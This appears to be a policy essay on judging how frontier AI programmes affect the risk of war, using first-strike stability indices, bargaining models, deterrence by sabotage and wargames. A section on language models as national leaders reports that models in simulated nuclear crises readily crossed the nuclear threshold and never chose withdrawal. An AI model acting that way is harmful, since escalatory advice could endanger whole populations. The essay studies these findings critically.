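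This effect could arrive sooner than a new submarine sensor, because a model's hacking skill is available as soon as training ends. The paper gives cybersecurity as its example of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good in a narrow area. Models also differ widely, as the government tests of Kimi K3 showed, so a single frontier programme could plausibly change what a government can do.

However, success against commercial software is weak evidence about nuclear command systems. Governments can keep these systems off other networks, and an attacker can't rehearse on the actual systems. Fearon makes the same point about isolated systems. But a defender that fears such an attack may adopt a more dangerous posture.

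The same model can help defenders find and repair weaknesses, so it matters who gets access first. An assessor could compare a general release with one that gives defenders several months' head start. But if only one country's defenders get the head start, the other country may see the programme as more threatening. Backup communications that don't depend on computers would help whoever builds them, whatever the developer decides about release.

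### Better missile defence

An imperfect missile defence works best against a small number of missiles, which is what a rival has left after a first strike. Such a defence can therefore give its owner a reason to strike first. Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, gives a worked example in *Thinking About America's Defense*, his 2008 memoir for RAND.

In the example, the United States has 5,000 missile warheads, the Soviet Union has 7,000, and each side can stop 3,800. If the United States strikes first, it can send 1,500 warheads that are accurate enough to destroy missile silos, and the Soviet defences stop them all. The Soviet Union replies with 7,000 warheads, and 3,200 get through. If the Soviet Union strikes first with its 5,000 accurate warheads, 1,200 get through and leave the United States with only 3,800. The Soviet defences can stop every one of those. So the Soviet Union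 can escape missile retaliation, but only by striking first. (American bombers could still retaliate.)

AI could help missile defences tell real warheads from decoys. Renewed American interest in missile defence, and Chinese and Russian complaints about it, are not evidence that AI has improved interception.

Fearon thinks AI won't produce a perfect defence, but even the far from perfect defences in Kent's example give one side a strong reason to strike first. Kent and Thaler (1990) studied American and Soviet forces in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* and concluded that nationwide defences would generally make a first strike more tempting. They thought a small enough defence might stop an accidental launch or a few missiles from a third country without this effect, but that the first phase of the American plan was already too big. An assessor whose programme could help with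 interception should therefore find out how large a defence the programme would serve.

### Less time to decide

Some experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues warned that AI could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Whether it does depends on which side's work it speeds up. In a hypothetical example, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The target country needs 12 minutes to confirm the warning and 8 to send orders and launch, so its leader has 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts confirmation to 4 minutes, the leader has 18. But if confirmation still takes 12 minutes and the attacker can use AI to disable communications 22 minutes into the missile's flight, the leader has 2 minutes.

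Faster planning can also make states worry more about deception. Pruet and colleagues describe "traps", moves that look attractive until someone works out the consequences many steps ahead. A state with a better planning system could set traps that its rival can't detect. A rival that suspects this may start refusing even honest offers.

There is little evidence on this pathway beyond warnings from people with relevant experience. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, has said that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. A model that produces plans in seconds won't shorten a crisis if officers still take a week to approve them. War games can show how officials behave when they have less time, but they need careful design. The most useful countermeasure is probably to have forces that can survive an attack, because leaders can then take longer to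 decide whether to retaliate.

### Kent and Thaler's first-strike index

Kent and his RAND colleague David Thaler combined some of these effects into a single index, described in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). First-strike stability exists when neither side thinks that the make-up and readiness of the two nuclear forces give the other a reason to strike first. It is narrower than crisis stability, which also depends on stress, wrong information and misjudged intentions, factors Kent thought no one could quantify.

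The calculation, as Kent describes it in his RAND memoir, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much of what each country values (its people, industry and so on) a war would destroy, depending on who strikes first.
2. Work out each country's cost: the damage it suffers, plus 0.3 times the share of the other country that it fails to destroy. Kent chose 0.3 because he thought leaders would care more about their own losses.
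3. Divide each country's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second.
4. Multiply the two ratios.

The result ranges from 0, when a country could strike first without any loss to itself, to 1, when neither country gains by striking first.

Suppose an AI programme would help country A find country B's submarines. These damage figures are invented:

| | Damage to A | Damage to B |
|---|---|---|
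| B strikes first | 80% | 65% |
| A strikes first, without the programme | 64% | 73% |
| A strikes first, with the programme | 37% | 73% |

Without the programme, A's cost is 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.72 if it strikes first and 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.91 if it strikes second, a ratio of about 0.80. B's ratio is about 0.85. The index is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68.

With the programme, B has fewer submarines left to retaliate with, so A's cost of striking first falls to 0.45 and its ratio to 0.50. If B's ratio stayed the same, the index would be 0.50 × 0.85 = 0.425.

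But B's ratio changes too, because B can now do less damage if it waits. This raises B's cost of striking second from 0.84 to 0.92 and lowers its ratio to 0.77, which makes the index about 0.39. The programme has given B more reason to strike first, even though B gained no new ability. An assessor who recalculated only the ratio of the country with the new technology would miss this.

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that cutting the number of weapons did little for stability and could even reduce it, because the types of weapon and where they were based mattered more. By the same reasoning, an AI system that finds submarines at sea could change stability a great deal, while one that finds them in port changes little because they were already easy targets there. Kent also concluded that sending more submarines to sea early in a crisis would improve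 stability, although many people see such preparations as a step towards war.

For the forces of 1989, the index was lowest at moderate levels of missile defence, when the United States could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,000 to 5,000. When Kent presented this result to a senior official in the American missile defence programme, the official pointed close to the least stable part of the chart and said it was where they wanted to be.

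Few assessors of AI programmes will have the secret data needed to calculate the index precisely, but they can still use rough ranges to compare a programme with its baseline. Kent normally used the index for comparison because he did not trust it as an absolute measure. He and his colleagues made hundreds of these calculations by hand, and he thought this helped them understand the results better than a computer model would have.

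### Fear of a permanent lead

The index is also fairly high when one side has a very strong missile defence and the other has none. Neither would gain much by striking first, because the defended side is already safe and the other can't save itself by attacking. But the index leaves out the years before the defence is ready, when the weaker side can see it coming and may want to attack while it still can. A large lead in AI could create the same temptation.

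Pruet and colleagues compare gradual and sudden gains from AI. If AI's benefits grow gradually as countries invest more, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If AI suddenly brings a decisive advantage, that country may prefer to attack before its rival gains it. Spiky AI, which is much better at some tasks than others, falls somewhere in between, since it could be decisive in cyberwarfare, for example, and unremarkable elsewhere.

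The leads in Epoch AI's data are weeks or months long, which fits the gradual picture better. But Pruet and colleagues note that new models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so whoever reaches one important threshold first may reach many. A lead would then cover more capabilities, but it wouldn't necessarily last longer.

The rival's beliefs may matter more than either pattern. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a government that fears an AI-enabled disarming strike might attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. An assessor therefore needs evidence of what the rival government expects, including what it has learned from the developer's publicity.

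Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures that would help judge how quickly a country could turn computing power into an advantage. The first is how much AI output of a given quality the country can produce in a given time. The second is how long it would take, after a political decision, to put its computing capacity to national use. A country with many scattered data centres might be able to produce a lot of output but take a long time to redirect those centres to national use.

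They also suspect that governments have done little so far because nobody can tell whether AI will be decisive, which may have created "a period of false stability". If they are right, a programme that settled the question could alarm a rival before anyone had used the model for military purposes. Kreps expects clearer information to steady relations, but it might do so only if it is reassuring.

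Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into three groups: making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive. Hiding a data centre makes an attack more likely to fail but adds to the rival's suspicions. A threat to retaliate is weak against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. Assurances can make peace more attractive, but only if the rival believes them.

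### A test for preventive attack

A simple bargaining model can show how large an expected shift in power has to be before a preventive attack makes sense. In each of two periods, a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1, such as influence over a region. The rising state offers a division, and the declining state accepts it or attacks. A war in the first period decides who gets both prizes.

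The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and p₂ later. An attack costs the declining state c, and d is the weight it puts on the later period. Its choice follows in four steps:

1. If it attacks now, it can expect (1 − p₁)(1 + d) − c.
2. If it waits, the rising state will later offer only just enough to prevent an attack, which is 1 − p₂ − c.
3. The most that the rising state can offer now is the whole of the first prize, so waiting is worth at most 1 + d(1 − p₂ − c).
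4. The declining state attacks if step 1 gives more than step 3, which simplifies to d(p₂ − p₁) > p₁ + (1 − d)c.

The formula holds when 1 − p₂ is at least c. If 1 − p₂ is less than c, the declining state would expect to lose more than it gained by attacking in the later period, so the rising state would offer it nothing.

With p₁ = 0.4, d = 0.9 and c = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.405. (These numbers are invented too.)

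| Rising state's later chance of winning | Left-hand side | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 1.135 | Peace is possible |
| 0.85 | 0.405 | 1.09 | 1.09 | Exactly balanced |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 1.045 | Attack |

If the rising state's later chance of winning a war is 0.9, the declining state attacks now, even if the rising state offers it everything today. The rising state would also promise it a bigger share later, but once stronger, it will have no reason to keep that promise. If the later chance of winning would be 0.8 without an AI programme and 0.9 with it, the programme causes a war that would not otherwise occur.

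Small changes in the cost of attacking have little effect. Doubling c to 0.10 raises the right-hand side only from 0.405 to 0.41, because a later attack would also cost more, which would reduce the rising state's later offer. But a large enough cost rules out an attack. Attacking now is worth 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.14, minus the cost, and waiting is worth at least 1 if the rising state offers the whole first prize. If the cost is above 0.14, the declining state never attacks in this example, however strong its rival becomes.

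A nuclear war would cause losses far greater than that for almost any prize. Judging by the model, attacks that bring the attacker only small losses therefore seem the more realistic danger between nuclear states. If sabotage could keep the rising state's chance at 0.4 when it would otherwise reach 0.8, it would be worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the declining state. Unless the rising state offered something in return for restraint, the declining state would gain from sabotage whenever its resulting losses were below 0.36, even though this shift in power is too small to make war unavoidable.

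The model assumes both states know all the numbers, whereas real governments guess at each other's strength and may bluff. It leaves out allies, domestic politics and accidents. It also treats war as decisive, but a real strike on data centres might only delay a programme and turn a competitor into an enemy. The rising state also has to recognise the danger and make a generous enough offer, which it may not do if it thinks its programme is purely commercial.

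Nobody can measure a chance of winning accurately enough to tell 80 per cent from 90, so it is more practical to work backwards. In this example, the rival would have to expect its chance of winning to fall from 60 per cent to below 15. An assessor can then ask whether the rival's officials talk and plan as though they expect a fall of roughly that size.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Every state would expect its rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance, so none would make one.

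Possible attacks range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds tampering with models and destroying the chip supply. It considers a standoff of this kind a possible default, and cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. These cases show that states sabotage dangerous projects, but they are poor evidence that the threat of sabotage deters anyone, since Germany and Iran both continued their programmes.

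If the threat did work, it would have an advantage over racing, because mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025). To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

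Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a state to act on a judgement about what a rival's project will become. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear, that nobody could monitor them properly, and that sabotage probably would not stop progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

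Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival has crossed the red line. Spies would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of years when it had, and in 10 per cent of years when it had not. The chance of a true alarm in a given year is then 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 per cent, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5 per cent. About 70 per cent of alarms would be false, and each false alarm could lead to an attack on a project that had not crossed the line.

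Making dangerous projects look different from ordinary ones may help. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that distinguish military AI systems from civilian ones, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. But these standards would not reveal a superintelligent system that a company trained for commercial reasons.

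*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that the arrangement's stability would also depend on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's work. If developers made their projects very hard to hack or infiltrate, missile strikes would be the only way left to stop them, which *Against racing to AGI* calls "a dangerously unstable situation". The precautions that keep thieves from copying a model also keep saboteurs out. That isn't a good reason to leave a model unprotected, since a stolen model would speed up the thief's own programme. But an assessment that recommends better security should consider what a frightened rival would do if it couldn't sabotage the project covertly.

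Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into lasting dominance. On this view, threats of sabotage will come anyway, and the practical question is whether governments can make them less dangerous.

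Proponents of deterrence by sabotage are probably right that a state will be tempted to sabotage its rivals' projects if it expects to fall far behind. The bargaining model gives the same result, and sabotage requires few resources compared with war. But their argument doesn't show that threats of sabotage would produce stability, because a state can be deterred only if it knows which projects its rivals will attack. Until governments agree on that, an assessor should treat possible sabotage as a risk of a programme, not as a safeguard against racing.

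The assessor of the fictional company's $6 billion programme could start by asking what else the new data centre will run. If it also handles hospital records and military logistics, a cyberattack meant to spoil a training run could be mistaken for an attack on the country. Moving training to a separate site would make that mistake less likely, but it would also give a saboteur a clearer target.

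## Using games, forecasts and expert panels

In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organise between American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

An indicator would have recorded the American move without showing how the Chinese team interpreted it. Equations have a similar gap, because someone has to supply the beliefs as inputs. An assessor can't use the bargaining model, for example, to find out how much weaker officials in Beijing expect their country to become. Games can also reproduce a little of the pressure on leaders in a crisis, who are tired, short of time and surrounded by colleagues who disagree. Forecasts and expert panels don't reproduce this pressure, but assessors can use them to put a number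 on a judgement.

### RAND's games on advanced AI

RAND's game Breakwater is about preventive attacks, one of the pathways to war that an assessor has to test. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) explains that the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force against parts of the other's AI industry, to protect its own lead or stop the other from reaching AGI first. The game's designers want to know when competitors would launch such attacks, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

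RAND presents the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. An assessor can use them to decide what to look for in a real rival, but not to estimate the probability of an attack. The question about beliefs matters most to the fictional company with the $6 billion programme, because its publicity could change how soon a foreign government expects AGI. An assessor could have some groups play with AGI expected in two years and others with AGI expected in ten, and compare how often each set of groups attacks.

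The rules of such a game must also specify what an attack achieves. Players will probably use a cyberattack more often if it always delays the rival by a year than if it delays the rival by two weeks, so an assessor should read this rule before interpreting the results.

RAND has more experience with its Day After AGI exercises. Rich Girven reports 52 two-hour runs, each using one of nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a run. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an acute crisis for the United States and a step towards a world transformed by AI. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion.

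In the Robot Insurgency scenario, four groups played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players' most important need was to find out who or what was responsible for the crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven runs, between June 2025 and April 2026, of a scenario in which China exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. These players had a similar problem, struggling to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart in time to respond. This difficulty supports Mueller's point that a threat to retaliate is weak against covert sabotage.

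The exercises can also show which beliefs lead to which decisions. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, the players' advice consistently depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI merely adds to biological threats or changes them completely. An assessor who knows which judgements matter can look for evidence on them.

In the Societal Warfare games, China attacks because the scenario requires it, so the games can help show how American officials might respond to sabotage but not whether China would attempt it. Someone assessing an American programme mostly needs a game in which the foreign team is free to do nothing. RAND's Tsunami game is closer to this, since *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) uses it to explore how national leaders behave as they bring AGI into their societies.

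### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game that simulates a years-long AI race. Typically, four teams play governments such as China and the United States and the leading AI companies. In 2024 the developers published lessons from 43 games played over four years. A race usually emerged between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system.

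Forty-three games is a large number for this field, and the finding about companies fits Brundage's evidence that real developers take less care under pressure. However, the lessons rely on the experience of the facilitators, who may remember games that ended in war better than less dramatic ones. Players in a game about an AI race may also assume that they are supposed to race.

A game in Paris shows how much a game's rules can shape its results. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players' decision to block exports is weak evidence of what such people might do. But the higher odds of invasion came from the moderator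 and are an assumption of the game, so an assessor who reported them as a finding would be presenting the designers' opinion as evidence.

| Game | Runs | What the designers supply | What an assessor can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakwater | Early plays | What an attack can achieve | What might push a competitor towards a preventive attack |
| Day After AGI | 52, across nine scenarios | The crisis, including any rival's part in it | Which facts and beliefs American advice depends on |
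| Intelligence Rising | 43 by 2024 | How AI advances, and some consequences of players' moves | How companies and governments affect each other's choices |

### Language models as national leaders

Games with human players are expensive, so researchers have begun using language models as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises that ran to more than 300 turns. All three readily crossed the nuclear threshold, though full strategic attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, and under pressure they at most reduced the level of violence.

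In an earlier experiment, Rivera and colleagues gave five models a choice of 27 actions, from negotiation to starting a war, over a simulated 14-day crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when the models escalated.

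In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected their game between two nuclear-armed states to escalate, but at first they couldn't produce escalation. The states avoided war, though they held some nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the states avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In both rounds the AI players set their own agendas. If a designer instead tells one side to win the dispute, any escalation that follows may come from that instruction.

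Other details of the set-up also affect the results. *Managing Escalation* found that two simple changes substantially reduced escalation in an existing wargame. It also cites tests in which a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States. Payne ran his games in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether prompting in another language, such as Japanese, makes a model more restrained about using nuclear weapons, an effect no one would expect a briefing paper's language to have on a prime minister.

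There is some direct evidence that models differ from people. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive and that changes in the scenario affected them significantly. The Cuban missile crisis offers a cruder comparison. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962, a kind of move that Payne's models never made. Models have no children living in a target city, and no generals or voters to answer to. Copies of a model also tend to repeat the same habits, so hundreds of turns by three models are closer to a sample of three players than one of hundreds.

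These experiments are better evidence of what a model might advise an official to do, which matters if governments consult models in a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests frontier models for such tendencies in escalation, proliferation and arms control. An assessor can also rehearse a game with models as players to find loopholes in the rules before inviting human participants.

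### Asking a panel of experts

When experts meet to assess a question, the most senior or most confident person may decide the answer. RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the early Cold War to avoid this. Experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds.

In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to look at American industry as a Soviet planner would and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. By the last round, the highest was only about twice the lowest. Nobody knows whether the estimates had also become more accurate, because they could not be checked against a Soviet planner's own.

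An expert panel assessing an AI programme is probably most useful for listing the ways a rival could respond. Its members can then turn the most important responses into questions that will have a clear answer by a set date.

### The same forecast, with and without the programme

Suppose the fictional company's assessor wants to know whether the main foreign rival will give its next model less than eight weeks of safety testing. A single forecast would estimate how likely this is, but not how the $6 billion programme would change that likelihood. The assessor therefore asks for two forecasts, one assuming the board approves the programme and one assuming it doesn't. The rest of the question stays the same, including the deadline and who will judge the outcome.

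The forecasters put the chance of shortened testing at 12 per cent with the programme and 8 per cent without it. All the numbers in this example are invented. If both forecasts are right, the programme adds 4 percentage points, or one extra case of shortened testing for every 25 such programmes.

The 4-point difference is much less reliable than the forecasts of 12 and 8. If each forecast is typically off by 3 points and the errors are unrelated, the difference is typically off by √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points, which is more than the difference itself. The true effect could easily be zero or twice the estimate.

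The errors in the two forecasts are usually related. A forecaster who is too optimistic about the rival will make both numbers too low, and subtracting one from the other cancels some of that error. If the errors have a correlation of r, the typical error in the difference is √(18 × (1 − r)). At r = 0.5 it is 3 points, still three-quarters of the estimated effect. The correlation would have to be about 0.94 for the difference to have the same proportional error as the 12 per cent forecast.

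It therefore helps if the same people answer both questions. But they can then see what the assessor is looking for, and someone who dislikes the programme can express that through the difference between their two answers. A second group, in which each person sees only one question, provides a partial check.

There is a worse problem, which more forecasters won't fix. The board's vote may itself be news about the rival. Say there is an even chance that the rival is already in a hurry. A hurried rival shortens its testing 14 per cent of the time and an unhurried one 6 per cent, whatever the company does. The board hears rumours, and approves the programme 75 per cent of the time if the rival is hurrying and 25 per cent if it isn't. Then:

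- if the board approves, the chance of shortened testing is 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 6 = 12 per cent;
- if it refuses, the chance is 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 6 = 8 per cent.

Both forecasts are accurate, and the programme has no effect. To avoid this mistake, the assessor can tell the forecasters to imagine that the board decides by tossing a coin on a given date, so that the decision gives no information about the rival.

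The estimate is also hard to correct from experience. The board will approve the programme or refuse it, so only one of the two forecasts can be checked against what happens. Even with many similar programmes, an assessor would need about 880 approvals and 880 refusals to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 12 and 8 per cent with the usual statistical test.

*AI 2040*, a scenario built around an international agreement on AI, gives that agreement roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. It also gives its plan only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, so the 48 per cent forecast will probably never be tested. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends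 on. The same objection applies to the forecast, which assumes governments that have chosen to sign. Those governments would be unusually willing to cooperate, and an agreement that reluctant governments signed under pressure would presumably be more likely to fail.

### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced results at that standard in July 2025.

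In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt recruited another group of forecasters. They expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, but it was 50 per cent. They did not underestimate progress in every area, as they overestimated how well image-recognition systems would resist deliberate tampering.

These forecasts concerned test scores, and there seems to be no comparable record for forecasts of how one developer's programme changes another's behaviour. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on political and economic questions, so they may judge a government's reaction better than a model's abilities, but that is a guess. Their errors about the speed of AI progress could still matter, because someone who expects slow progress will see little reason for a rival to panic, and may make both forecasts too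 low and the gap between them too small.

An assessor can at least test the panel before relying on it, by asking its members ten or twenty questions that will resolve within three months, such as whether the rival will announce a new data centre. The results would show whether the members know the subject, but not whether they can estimate a programme's effect.

### Safeguards

The sponsor of a game may want a particular result. A working group of wargamers warned in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) that deception can enter at every phase, starting with the sponsor's first contact with the people who will run the game. The group said a valid game needs an objective that suits gaming, play that follows the design, and honest and complete reporting. It also noted that a game can do more harm than good. This is plausible, since a vivid game may persuade a board of a claim that has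 no evidence behind it. Whoever convenes the exercise should therefore write down the question and how it will be scored before anyone plays.

The team playing the rival needs people who know that country. Swaine's simulation exposed a misreading because it included a Chinese team, which misread a signal. American officials playing China might have recognised the signal at once, since they would have sent the same one. If nobody from the country can take part, people who have negotiated with its government or worked in its AI industry are the next best choice. The other teams should also be varied, because engineers and diplomats will notice different things about a data centre.

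Organisers should repeat each game with new players. If no team attacks in four runs, the true rate of attack under those rules could still be as high as 53 per cent (at that rate, four peaceful games in a row would happen about one time in 20). After 20 peaceful runs, the upper limit falls to 14 per cent. To measure a programme's effect, organisers should randomly assign groups to play with or without it. Even then, a difference across a small number of games could be due to chance. If teams attacked in 6 of 10 games with the programme and 2 of 10 without, a gap at least that large would occur about 17 per cent of the time if the programme made no difference.

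Organisers should publish the rules with the results and mark whether each event came from the players, the dice or the moderator. If the result depends on a disputed rule, such as how long a cyberattack delays a training run, they should change the rule and play again.

Averaging a panel's forecasts hides dissent. An average of 12 per cent could mean that all ten members said 12, or that nine said 5 and one said 75. If the dissenter is the only member who has worked in the rival's defence ministry, the board should hear that person's reasons before it sees the average.

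## Who should assess, with what access and how much secrecy

Whoever convenes a game or a panel chooses the players, the rules and the questions, so an assessment depends heavily on who runs it. Five kinds of organisation could run one: the developer, a defence ministry, a civilian agency such as a national AI institute, a legislature's own analysts, or an international body.

No candidate assessor has all the necessary information, which includes secrets from at least three sources. The developer knows how large its training run will be, whether the method is new, how staff will use the model before release and how long testers will have. Competing developers know their own schedules. Intelligence agencies have the best guesses about what foreign governments believe and how well their nuclear forces could survive an attack. An assessor who sees only the developer's plans can say something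 about how competitors might respond, but very little about the risk of war.

The foreign part of the assessment also takes specialist knowledge. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington research organisation, considers four interpretations of China's AI policy and concludes that the truth is a messy mix of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but Chinese developers and officials do not organise their work around it as people in Silicon Valley do. An assessor who missed this might expect Beijing to treat every large American training run as a bid for AGI.

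### The developer and its embedded evaluators

A developer can begin assessing an AI programme before outsiders know it exists. But the people who know most about the programme usually want it to go ahead, as the sponsors of weapons programmes did in the 1970s, and competitors may not trust the developer's findings.

Outside evaluators who work inside the company could help. Dario Amodei proposed that the whole industry adopt this arrangement in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Neither is known to have promised that the evaluators would examine effects on arms races.

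Embedded evaluators would be well placed to detect competitive pressure, because they could keep a record of changes in release plans, which nobody outside the companies had for Claude 3 or R1. Suppose an evaluator notes the company's planned release date and testing time every Friday. One Friday the plan allows ten weeks of testing. A rival announces a model the following Tuesday, and by the next Friday the plan allows seven weeks and an earlier release. The evaluator can then ask the managers why they changed it. The record and the managers' answers would be better evidence of competitive pressure than anything now public.

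An evaluator in one company still sees only one side of a race. A single organisation working in both companies would see both sides, but it would also hold each company's future plans, and competition law limits how far rivals may share such plans, even through a third party. The organisation would need separate teams and a rule about which combined results it could release. Either company could also end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

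### The Pentagon and Section 1535

A defence ministry probably knows better than any civilian body whether a new submarine sensor would frighten a rival, but it also wants the technology. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports in *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية* that the Pentagon made agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI in secret work such as planning operations and choosing targets. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that in September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the department's digital and AI chief, rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament". That month Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the Pentagon could be very good at assessing risks but had avoided the responsibility, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava in *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*.

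Congress has nonetheless given the Pentagon the nearest thing to an official assessor, the AI Futures Steering Committee. The text of the law, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives it six duties:

1. write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist;
2. forecast where AI models and related technologies are heading, including towards AGI;
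3. assess where adversaries' AI technology, operations and military doctrine are heading;
4. analyse how advanced AI would affect the Pentagon's own networks and commanders;
5. develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with safeguards, costs and measurable goals;
6. analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop ways to counter it.

The third and sixth duties require the committee to study adversaries, but no duty requires it to study how American programmes change what those adversaries do. The committee could do so anyway under the third, since it can't forecast China's path well without asking what China is reacting to. But it might choose not to, just as the officials who sent Congress one-paragraph statements in 1976 were free to write more and didn't. Congress could add a seventh duty, for example to assess how planned American programmes would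 change adversaries' pace, safety effort and military posture, compared with realistic alternatives.

The membership has a similar gap. The law names 13 posts but omits the under secretary for policy, whose office works on nuclear strategy and on relations with other countries' armed forces. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff share the chair, and the other members are mostly the second-in-command of each service and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance. The defence secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department, but the law gives the State Department no seat.

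The rules on disclosure are better. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027 in unclassified form, with a classified annex if needed, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. The original 1975 law on impact statements had no such requirement.

It is harder to predict whether the report will be any good. Because the committee has no staff or budget, Basumallik and colleagues expect its busy members to be tempted to delegate the work to subordinates, who might meet the legal requirements but put off the difficult disagreements. They see some hope in a March 2026 letter from Senator Jim Banks asking the Pentagon to brief congressional staff on its plans within 60 days. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether the committee has ever met. The committee's authority expires on 31 December 2027, and it has no further obligations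 to Congress in the 11 months after the report.

A possible successor would have more people and more time. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), a Republican proposal from June 2026 for the 2027 defence act, would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the Pentagon's digital and AI chief. The initiative would run war games, plan for AI crises and maintain a permanent group of analysts studying China's military AI. At least half of its technical staff would need graduate training or similar experience in AI, and some would spend 90 days or more working at leading AI companies. These placements would teach officials how frontier programmes work, but officials who hope to be hired by the companies may become less critical of them.

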